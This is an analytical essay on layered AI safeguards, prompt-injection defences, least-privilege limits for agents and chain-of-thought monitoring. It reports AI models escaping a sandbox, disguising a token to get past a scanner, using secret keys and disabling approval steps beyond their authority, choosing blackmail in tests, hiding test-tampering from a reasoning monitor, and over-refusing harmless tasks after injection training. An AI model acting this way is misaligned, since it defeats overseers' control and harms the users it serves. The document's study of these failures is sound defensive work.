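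The second safeguard may still be worth adding. With independent errors, it stops a further 9% of attacks and blocks about a further 1% of harmless requests. A correlation of 0.5 halves both figures, so the ratio between them stays the same. Correlation is a bigger problem when a developer needs to reach a particular level of safety. Suppose five safeguards all give the same decision on half of the requests and decide independently on the rest. Together they miss 5% of attacks, hardly better than two such safeguards, but they block more harmless requests, about 3%. Adding more safeguards of this kind would never bring the misses below 5%.

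Two safeguards' misses can also be more or less correlated than their false positives. If the safeguards share their misses but not their false positives, the pair misses 5.5% of attacks and still blocks 2% of harmless requests. Since nearly all requests are harmless, a developer who measures only the misses could overlook most of the pair's errors.

### False positives in long tasks

Repeated checks accumulate false positives in the same way as several safeguards do. If a safeguard checks each of the n calls in an agent's task, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task at least once is

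1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A safeguard that checks every call an agent makes, with a false positive rate of 0.1% per call, interrupts about 2% of 20-call tasks and about 39% of 500-call tasks. Adding a second independent safeguard with the same false positive rate raises the share of interrupted 500-call tasks to about 63%. To interrupt no more than 2% of 500-call tasks, a single safeguard could wrongly flag only about one call in 25,000. A false positive rate that seems negligible in a chatbot can therefore make an agent unreliable, even if the classifier hasn't changed. How much an interruption disrupts a task depends on whether the agent can retry the step.

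These figures probably overstate how many tasks the safeguard interrupts, because false positives tend to cluster. Suppose that one task in 100 involves computer security, and that the safeguard wrongly flags 10% of calls in those tasks and none in the others. The average is still 0.1% per call, but the safeguard interrupts only about 1% of 500-call tasks, including practically all those on security. The engineer with the login bug would therefore be more likely to be interrupted than the formula suggests, and a colleague designing a web page would be much less likely.

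False positives can also cluster within a task, because text that triggers a classifier once may stay in the agent's context and trigger it again. Estimating interruptions per task from the rate on single requests could therefore give a figure that is too high or too low, so a provider needs to measure them on whole tasks of different kinds.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether layers add up as their designers expect. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak refusal training:

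- a guard model, which is a safety classifier with 8 billion weights
- two probes that read the model's internal activity
- two filters that look for unusual text
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a voting safeguard, which gets answers to several slightly scrambled copies of a request and goes with the majority.

An automated attacker that knew about the safeguards then tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, in three separate runs.

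The attacker succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model. The guard model cut this to 3% and the voting safeguard to 65%, while the other five made no clear difference. Because the guard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six without it. If those six failed independently, the attacker would succeed against all of them about 14% of the time, the product of its six separate success rates. A more careful prediction, which counts only the requests on which every safeguard had failed when tested alone, gave 47%. In the test, the attacker succeeded 57% of the time against all six together. The best of the six had allowed 65% alone, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points.

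Much of the overlap in failures came from the requests themselves. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack twice against the unprotected model, its successes in the two runs correlated at about 0.62. No pair of safeguards correlated clearly above this. Controlling for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the association among the safeguards other than the guard model, so most of their shared failure can't be attributed to a shared weakness. The reduction was only 34% on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, so the 71% figure doesn't hold for every model.

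The guard model did much worse against a different attacker, a language model that rewrote the requests. This attacker got past it 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts. A stack that relies on one good layer can therefore do well in one test and much worse in another.

The combined safeguards led the model to refuse more harmless requests than the formula predicts. Out of 100 harmless requests, the unprotected model refused 8. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 requests were refused with at least one of them in place. Independent refusals would have brought that to 81, so the overlap should have helped users. But with all the safeguards in place, the model refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. The formula for two safeguards assumes that each judges the same request without affecting the other. Here, the system prompt and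 the scrambled copies changed what the model produced, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately.

With Llama-2-7b-chat, none of 300 attacks got through the full stack, but the stack also refused all 100 harmless requests. The model alone refused half of those harmless requests.

The experiment tested small, old models on single requests, and its harmless requests were counterparts to the harmful ones, so the 83% figure does not estimate over-refusal in ordinary use. One probe, set to block about 1% of general requests, blocked 26% of these harmless ones. The experiment is better evidence that testing safeguards separately can mislead than it is of how badly a commercial product would perform.

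Anthropic's probe and second-stage classifier are a more favourable example, because they tend to make different mistakes and the system combines their scores. When either safeguard can block a request alone, users get the false positives of both. When the scores are combined, a clearly low score from one can outweigh a borderline high score from the other.

### Why safeguards fail on the same requests

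Some overlap arises even between safeguards that have nothing in common. Suppose half of all attacks are plain and neither safeguard ever misses them. The other half are disguised, and each safeguard misses 20% of those, independently of the other. Each misses 10% of attacks overall, but together they miss 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%, twice what multiplying the overall rates would suggest. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general rule as

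P(both fail) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b and t are the two parts' chances of failing on a given case, E is the average over cases, and the covariance, Cov, is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. This result comes from older research on software. Knight and Leveson (the same Nancy Leveson who developed STPA) compared 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow.

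AI safeguards can share more than hard cases. Ghanem lists the same training data, base model, vendor and tools, and similar training procedures. Buying a classifier from another company removes only some of these links, since both companies may have trained on the same public text or built on the same model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) raises the same concern about guardrails for robots and calls for measures of shared failure risk.

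Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern extends to safeguards, more accurate classifiers could each miss fewer attacks, but a larger share of the attacks they miss could be the same.

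Kim and colleagues' 60% is not the ρ in the formula. A safeguard only allows or blocks, so two safeguards that are both wrong about a request have always made the same mistake. Defence in depth depends on how often both are wrong at once, which the 60% does not measure.

Studies of groups of models come closer to the practical question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that groups of three models were not consistently safer than their best member, and that many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous. However, a majority vote can overrule a correct minority, and at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. If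 each safeguard had a veto instead, a single one could block a harmful request that the others missed, but a false alarm from any of them would also block a user.

Safeguards can also fail together because they rely on the same cue. Refusal training and classifiers can both learn to react to requests whose wording or general meaning resembles an attack. Both might then react to the engineer's request and miss an attacker's request phrased in innocent language. Even completely different text classifiers would miss a phishing request, because the web page behind the link isn't part of their input.

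Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they have different information and different powers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted input cannot defeat every layer. In the coding assistant, adding a permission check in ordinary software to a text classifier would probably help more than adding a second classifier. Ghanem similarly argues that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Neither can establish whether the rule being checked was the right one.

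Training methods can share failures too. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model learning early to fake good behaviour. Three of the cheaper methods, training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, were vulnerable to the same five conditions, largely because they rely on the same basic training process. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable.

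Dung and Mai's comparison consists of judgements, some of which are inconsistent. For example, they write that the method of iterated amplification may be prone to deception, but their table lists it as not prone. The comparison also leaves out monitors and other safeguards that act after training, which Dung and Mai regard as promising partly because they work differently.

### Safe parts that combine unsafely

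Harm is possible even when every safeguard works as intended. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed this with pairs of models. One model was capable but refused harmful requests, and the other accepted them but was too weak to carry out most of them. A user could give the difficult, harmless parts of a task to the capable model and the easy, harmful parts to the weak one. On one programming task, a pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

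The capable model never produced anything harmful, so better refusal training would not have helped. A classifier checking each of its requests separately would have found nothing harmful either. Reviewing all the requests from the account might reveal a pattern, but the user could be running the weak model on their own computer, where the provider cannot see it.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because GPT-4 graded the results, the tasks were artificial, and some pairs of models gained much less than others. But Jones and colleagues found that success tended to rise as either model improved. They recommend testing a new model alongside existing ones and retesting it later, since another company's release can change what people can do with the first model. Bengio and colleagues report that splitting a harmful task into smaller steps still gets round safeguards in 2026.

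A pair of models does not always create this problem. In Anthropic's fallback, for example, the weaker model has refusal training of its own.

A safeguard may even help an attacker if it doesn't suit the model it protects. The voting safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment relies on scrambling to spoil an attack, so that the model refuses most of the scrambled copies. But if small changes to a request easily disrupt the model's refusals, scrambling may turn those refusals into answers. On one set of prompts, Llama-2-7b-chat gave harmful answers to 42% without the safeguard and 53% with it. The difference could be due to chance, but the same safeguard clearly helped Vicuna, so a developer cannot assume that a layer tested on one model will protect another.

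Making a model follow instructions more strictly can likewise reduce one risk and increase another. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) point out in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that operators set an agent's limits in written instructions, while attackers use written instructions to override them. A coding assistant that follows instructions more strictly is more likely to stay in the test copy of the site, as its operator asked. If it cannot tell who wrote an instruction, it is also more likely to obey one hidden in a customer's bug report. Training a model to be more obedient reduces both risks only if it also teaches the model whose instructions to follow. This argument is based on how agents work and doesn't establish how large either effect is.

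In Alotaibi and Ahmed's results, the system prompt that encourages refusal cut the second attacker's success rate from 22% to 7% but made no difference to the first attacker's. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 39%.

The same problem can affect an agent's checks on its own work. Wibowo and Polyzos describe agents that revise their plans in response to criticism, which can catch mistakes. But if an attacker can plant a criticism that the plan is too cautious, the agent may remove its own safety limits. An agent that responds more readily to criticism would benefit more when the criticism is honest, but it would also be easier to mislead. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore want checks outside the prompt as well. For example, a permission check in ordinary software would still hold even if the model followed the planted criticism.

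## Giving the model tools: why refusing bad requests does not make actions safe

Developers designed refusal training for chatbots, where the harm is usually in the words the model writes. When a model can also delete records, move money or change a login page, the same command may be routine from one user and a serious abuse from another. A permission check can stop an action whose text looks harmless, because it compares the action with the user's permissions, which refusal training does not do.

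### Harm in the text and harm in the action

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, distinguish content harm from action harm. Content harm is a property of the output. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asked for them, so a developer can train a model to recognise such text and withhold it. Action harm depends on things outside the output. An action is over-privileged if it uses authority that the user did not grant. It also matters whether the instruction behind the action came from the user or from material that an attacker had tampered with.

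The distinction is not this clear-cut. A phishing email is only text, but its harm depends on the web page behind the link. For agents, though, the distinction helps identify risks that a filter for dangerous text will usually miss.

In Li and Zhao's main example, an agent that can delete user accounts receives a request to remove user 7731 as a demonstration of the deletion feature for quality testing. The text of the resulting command, delete_user(7731), is harmless. Li and Zhao consider the deletion harmful because a demonstration could not authorise it and because the request came from a document the agent had retrieved. The original model refused, but a version with extra training against prompt injection deleted the account.

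*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), the earlier paper that documents this case, shows only the request and the two replies, with no retrieved document. The original model answered as if its user had asked. The example illustrates missing authority well, but it does not show that the model mistook a document for its user.

Li and Zhao call an action aligned when it meets three conditions:

- competence: the action accomplishes what the user intended
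- restraint: the action stays within the authority granted, so auth(a) ⊆ A
- resistance: the action is free of an attacker's control, including control through injected instructions.

### What a refuse-or-comply score leaves out

Many safety tests label each request as harmless or malicious and give the model a point for complying with a harmless request or refusing a malicious one. The table shows this scoring for the engineer who asks the model to fix her login bug and email her customer, a request labelled harmless.

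| What the assistant does | Competence | Restraint | Resistance | Refuse-or-comply score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug in the test copy and emails the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Does the same, but also uses an administrator's password to try the fix on live accounts | Yes | No | Yes | Correct |
| Refuses because the request concerns a security flaw | No | Yes | Yes | Incorrect |
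| Fixes the bug, but attaches the source code to the email because hidden text in the bug report asked for it | Yes | Depends on what she allowed the email to contain | No | Correct |

Li and Zhao call the score "provably blind" to excess authority because auth(a) does not appear in its formula, so a change in auth(a) cannot affect the score. This is a fair objection to any test that records only refusals, but some tests of agents already measure authority directly.

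*FORTIS* (2026), by a team that includes Li and Zhao, gives models ordinary tasks with email, online shopping and files, and checks whether they follow the principle of least privilege by choosing the narrowest capability that will do the job. According to Li and Zhao's summary, the strongest model chose the wrong skill (a packaged set of instructions and tools) in more than a third of requests. Fewer than 15% of requests stayed within least privilege from start to finish. The tasks involved no attacker, so even a model that refused every malicious request could have failed them.

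Li and Zhao trace the problem partly to how developers design tools. A tool that searches one folder needs the folder's name, while a tool that searches the whole account may need no details, which makes the broader tool easier to call. If they are right, developers could reduce over-privilege without retraining the model, by requiring more information for broad tools than for narrow ones.

### Training against prompt injection

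Developers usually train a model to resist prompt injection by showing it examples of material with and without planted instructions. The StruQ method puts different markers around the user's instructions and the outside material so that the model can learn which to obey. SecAlign uses preference training to favour responses that ignore planted instructions over those that follow them. Meta's version, Meta SecAlign, adds a separate message type for untrusted material.

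As with refusal training, a model can learn surface features of these examples instead of the intent behind them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), which Li and Zhao also co-wrote, notes that attacks in the training data often appear late in the prompt, contain certain phrases or concern a few topics. According to Li and Zhao's summary, a single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, and models rejected harmless reasoning up to 90% of the time when it came late in the prompt.

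*The Autonomy Tax* tests how such training affects agents. The "tax" is the resulting loss in their ability to complete tasks. Li and Zhao tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection covering office files, banking, travel and workplace messages. Each agent had ten steps to finish a task. At each step, there was a 30% chance that the researchers would add an attack-like phrase to the tool's output, but they included no real attacks.

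| Model | Defence | Failed at first step | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

At the first step, no tool had returned anything yet, so the planted phrases cannot explain the failures there. Most of StruQ's failures were malformed commands, while SecAlign's were refusals. When asked to find a quarterly report, one SecAlign model replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the file tools.

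After a failure, the harness prompts the model to try again, so a model that keeps failing for the same reason uses up its steps. Mistral with SecAlign looked up a bank balance as asked, then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer that was supposed to follow.

The headline range of 47% to 77% covers StruQ and SecAlign but leaves out Meta SecAlign, which did almost as well as an undefended model. Training against injection does not always severely impair an agent. Llama with StruQ failed at the first step in 77.3% of its tasks but still completed 80.4% of them, so it often recovered. In every row, the completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100%, which means no agent ever finished with a wrong answer. One would expect models of this size to make some such mistakes, so the completion rates may be too high for all of them.

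The evidence that the training also made the models less secure is weaker. On a set of 289 attacks, the undefended Llama-3 refused 82.7%, compared with 37.4% for StruQ and 26.7% for SecAlign. But the researchers chose 160 of those attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended model did not, and the other 129 because they got past several defended models. That selection almost guaranteed the result for Llama. On Mistral, StruQ refused 18.0% of the attacks, slightly more than the undefended model's 12.8%. Some of the attacks were also not injections. In one, a user who claims to be writing a novel about exploits asks for realistic dialogue.

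Li and Zhao say that they built the set to show what kinds of failure occur, not how common they are. But in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, they write that the defended model carries out requests like the account deletion 78% of the time, without mentioning how they chose the attacks. The case shows that a defence can make a model less safe on a particular request, but not that these defences make models less safe on average.

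Li and Zhao also object that Meta SecAlign is circular, because developers have to know which text is hostile before they can mark it as untrusted. That seems wrong for agents, because the harness can mark everything that tools return, such as a bug report, as untrusted without checking whether it is hostile. When Li and Zhao did this, the model completed 89.7% of the tasks. They count the model's never warning about the planted phrases as a failure, but a user would probably want it to ignore them and finish the job.

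Results from larger models are more encouraging. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker that keeps producing new injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside material in the company's own tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

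Those figures are good enough to make the small-model results a poor guide to the best current systems, but an agent's actions still need limits in case it is hijacked. At OpenAI's rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI says that its method preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but the card doesn't report how many harmless tasks the training disrupted.

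### A model that kept trying

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody attacks it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods did this when employees began to use it. OpenAI had tested the model before this limited release, but the existing tests had missed the behaviour.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the contest's rules called for public submissions on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocked outside access. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the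 method and used it.

The incident resembles a prompt injection without an attacker. The contest rules were legitimate but had no authority over the model, which put them ahead of its actual instructions. As far as their behaviour shows, earlier models were just as inclined to submit their results, but they gave up when the sandbox stopped them. The new model's greater persistence made it better at both research and getting out of the sandbox.

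In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect the whole string. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A reviewer who saw only one command at a time might have found each one acceptable.

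OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it to a limited group:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, after finding that its models became worse at this as a task went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and of the monitor's interventions.

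OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating is less reassuring for one miss, in which the model's commands were stuck and it issued an instruction to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine. The instruction failed only because it timed out.

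OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. It gives no numbers for the replay or for interruptions from the safeguards. It does acknowledge that the first version was deliberately conservative and that the company has since been reducing unnecessary pauses. Because OpenAI made all four changes together, its account cannot show whether the training or the monitor contributed more to this result.

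### Limits enforced outside the model

Under least privilege, the system limits what the agent can do while carrying out a request, rather than deciding whether to accept it. *PRISM* (2026) explains that mainstream products instead authorise every connected tool once, at the start of a session, so that the system doesn't have to make permission decisions later. An assistant that needs to read one file may therefore be able to make payments throughout the session.

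*ToolFence* (2026) describes a stricter design. Before the agent sees any outside material, a separate language model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a plan stating which tools the task may use, how many times, and with what details. For the engineer, the plan might allow the assistant to read the login code, change the test copy, run the tests and send one email. Ordinary software then checks every command the agent proposes against the plan. The software takes its description of each tool from a trusted list, so the planning model cannot gain authority by describing a dangerous tool as harmless.

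A plan should restrict the details of each action as well as the choice of tool. *ToolFence* gives the example of a payment tool, send_money(recipient, amount). If the plan allows the tool without restricting the recipient, a hijacked agent can still choose who gets the money. In the engineer's case, the plan should allow the email to go only to the address in the company's customer records. If the software accepted any address that appeared in the bug report, whoever wrote the report could choose the recipient.

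Suppose a hidden sentence in the report tells the assistant to email the customer database to a stranger. Even if the assistant is fooled into proposing the email, the check stops it, because the system fixed the permitted recipient before the assistant read the report. When a command falls outside the granted permissions, Li and Zhao suggest that the checker narrow the command or refer it to a person.

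The planning model is safe from instructions planted in the bug report because it has not read the report, but this also means it cannot know which actions the report will show to be necessary. If the flaw is in a shared library outside the login code, the assistant needs authority that the plan did not include. The system can block a legitimate repair, interrupt the engineer, or grant more authority in advance and give up some protection.

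Li and Zhao argue that the check at the boundary is mechanical and so cannot learn misleading shortcuts from wording. That is true of the comparison between an action and the grant, but not of the grant itself when a language model has to derive it from an ordinary sentence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task may have several reasonable limits, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for a wider limit than the user intended. It recommends judging such systems by their false denials, delays and demands on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

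Setting limits also takes more work than listing tools. A developer has to decide what data a tool may return to the model and how much authority an agent may pass to another agent that it starts. Even when each agent has its own limits, several agents together can cause harm. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread over several agents may combine. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can send messages outside the company, together they could leak the records while each stays within its own limits.

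*PRISM* gives some idea of how far a system can cut permissions. It estimates which tools a task needs by testing how the chance of success changes when a tool is removed. It reduced the permissions given to each role by 78.3%, while agents completed 78.2% of tasks. The share of the system that a hijacked agent could affect fell from 100% to 15.9%. Measuring any drop in task completion would require comparing the 78.2% with the same agents' completion rate when they had every permission.

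Limits may also help an agent finish its work. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested a business assistant on 25 scenarios. It completed 23 with their limits in place, without carrying out any unsafe actions, and 17 with the limits selectively switched off. The limited version received specific error messages, such as one identifying a missing required detail, and used them to correct its next attempt. The other version retried after vague errors or falsely reported success.

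The people who built the system ran this small test, and many of its scenarios were the kinds of failure they had designed the system to stop. The test's most useful result is that ordinary permission checks missed two mistakes. In both cases, the version without the added limits changed the wrong customer's record, and the application allowed it because the command was valid and the user had permission to change either record. Permission checks only cover what a user is allowed to change, so they couldn't detect that the user meant a different customer. Sohail and Haider's system handles such cases by asking which record the user means before it acts.

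### Can training make actions safe?

Li and Zhao conclude that action safety "cannot be installed in weights", because what the model reads doesn't include the user's intent and authority. They see this as a reason not only to add external limits but to remove defences from the model altogether.

The claim is partly right, because training cannot supply facts that are missing from the model's input. Suppose two employees send an agent the same request to delete an account, and only one of them has the right to do so. If the model receives identical text from both, it cannot tell them apart. Treating them the same means either deleting the account for the unauthorized employee or refusing the authorized one.

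Instead of deleting or refusing, the agent can look up the permission or ask for confirmation, which is safe whether or not the deletion was authorized. Developers can train it to do so. The model's input also often states what the agent is authorized to do. *OverAct* (2026), for example, uses system prompts that list the tools permitted for a request or tell the agent to do only what the user explicitly asked. Li and Zhao observe that a model's output does not contain the granted authority and then say the same of its input, which does not follow.

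The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra show how much a clear statement of authority can affect a model's behaviour. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The weights were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the text. This is evidence against the idea that authority cannot be conveyed to the model through its input, although even a clear instruction did not work every time. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

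Li and Zhao's own example supports this. Given only the request, the original model refused to delete user 7731 because it could not verify that the test was authorised. Although Li and Zhao call that model undefended, its developer had already put it through preference training, so its refusal probably came from training too.

The rest of their evidence is narrow. They cite three studies in support of the claim, all of them their own. *The Autonomy Tax* used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while *FORTIS* tested leading models that had no special training in least privilege. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes such training, which teaches agents to retry after a temporary failure with the same level of access before they seek more. If this works, developers can change a model's preference for broad tools through training.

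Anthropic has better evidence that the kind of training matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas where they could act through tools. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but it did not carry over reliably to agents.

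Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an agent declining similar temptations reduced misaligned choices only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the agent declined, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of agent examples, although it contained no tools. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training exercises also helped, even when the tools were of no use for the request.

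These experiments are evidence that training can affect how a model acts. They provide less evidence about permissions, because the context shows that blackmail is wrong, but nothing in a command to open a folder shows whether the user allowed it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score on that test without reducing misalignment elsewhere. After scores on the original blackmail tests had improved, Anthropic searched simulated deployments and found further harmful behaviour by agents.

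### What changed between Sol and Astra

OpenAI's system card contains the most direct test of trained restraint. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions telling the agent when to get the user's approval. The released product includes the policy. The table shows the share of cases with a bad outcome.

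| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Without the written policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% with Sol to 6.8% with Astra. In the versions that users get, which include the policy, it fell from 7.4% to 4.3%. Giving Sol the policy, a few paragraphs of text, reduced its unauthorised transactions almost as much as replacing it with Astra did. The policy was much less effective on messages to outsiders.

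OpenAI says it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy. That training is a likely cause of the improvement, but the card does not isolate its effect. Astra is also more capable and had different training data, and OpenAI changed how it graded behaviour during reinforcement learning. A fair test would compare two versions of Astra that differed only in the training on careful action. The card also does not report how many of these tasks each model completed. Every task could be completed safely, but a model that stopped early more often would have had fewer chances to do harm.

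Other results suggest that Astra learned something more general than how to handle payments. OpenAI built two of its tests after it finished training Astra. In one, a second AI system had just denied the model permission to run a command. Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, and Astra still did in 19%.

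OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitor found 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, which reveals less about misconduct in Astra than in Sol, so the true difference could be smaller. Two of Astra's cases show why restraint is hard to learn. A user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret key from its settings and used it to read Slack messages. Another user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra built it, gave it every available permission and switched off the approval step. Each action served the user's purpose and would have counted as a success if scored only on whether the model refused or complied.

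### Using training and limits together

Li and Zhao's proposal to remove defences from the model makes sense for Mistral with SecAlign, which completed only one task in 97, but it would be a mistake for a model like Astra. The strongest reason is that the long-running model escaped from its sandbox. The sandbox was the kind of external limit that Li and Zhao recommend, and it failed because the model kept looking for a flaw.

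The strength of an external limit therefore depends partly on how the model responds to it. Suppose that one in 100 variations of a forbidden command would get past a check. A model that stops after its first denial succeeds 1% of the time. A model that tries 200 variations, each with an independent chance, succeeds 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% of the time. Training a model to accept a denial doesn't fix the flaws in the check, but it makes the model far less likely to find one. This training becomes more valuable as models become more persistent.

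Training is also needed to prevent harm from actions the user is authorized to take. If the engineer lets the assistant read the code and email the customer, a permission check may not detect that the email contains the code. It will also allow a change to the wrong customer's record. In these cases, safety depends on the model correctly interpreting what she meant, or on someone else catching the mistake.

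External limits guard against failures that training has made rare but not eliminated. In the UK institute's tests, Astra often asked for permission before doing something doubtful, but sometimes went ahead after only an automatic reply. A limit requiring approval from a real account would have stopped it. Limits are most useful where a mistake would do serious harm and the rule is easy to state. Few login repairs require the power to delete customers' accounts, so withholding it hardly hinders the work and protects the accounts even if the model is fooled.

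When a rule is hard to state, a strict limit blocks more legitimate work, and the model's trained judgement is more useful. The coding assistant might have broad freedom in the test copy, where the engineer can undo its mistakes, but no password for the live site. If the repair turns out to need that password, the software has to withhold it, and the model has to stop and explain the problem instead of searching the company's files for a password somebody left there.

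## Monitoring and testing: when one safety measure weakens the evidence for another

A developer tests a model before release and monitors it afterwards to find out whether training and permissions work. Improvements elsewhere in the system can make the results of both harder to interpret. For example, a more capable model may write down less of what it is doing, and if a model behaves better, that may be partly because it suspects it is being tested.

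### How a monitor uses written reasoning

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out a series of steps called its chain of thought. These steps go back into the model as input, so it can use them to work out its answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read them too. Suppose the coding assistant copies the customer database to a new folder, which could be part of a backup or a theft. The monitor can let it continue if it has just written that it needs a copy to test the login repair, or raise an alarm if it has written that the engineer doesn't need to know about the copy.

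Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and answers alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from rival AI companies and several institutes, recommended investing in monitoring models' reasoning but warned that this method might be fragile. It asked developers to consider how each training decision would affect monitorability.

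A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what influenced its answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures may understate how informative the reasoning was. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint were rated faithful by other measures. Even so, when a monitor finds no admission of misconduct in the reasoning, that is only weak evidence that none occurred.

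### Why developers keep the reasoning from graders

If a monitor can find bad intentions in the reasoning, a developer may want to penalise them during training. Suppose a coding model can either solve a task honestly or cheat by tampering with the tests that score its work. The developer uses the reward

R = task score − c·m

where m is 1 if the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning and 0 otherwise, and c is the penalty. Say an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.3 on average, cheating earns 1, and c is 0.8. Cheating openly is then worth 0.2, less than honest work. But cheating without writing about it is worth 1, so training favours that if the model ever tries it. The number of alarms falls whether the model has stopped cheating or stopped mentioning it, and the developer can no longer tell which from the alarms.

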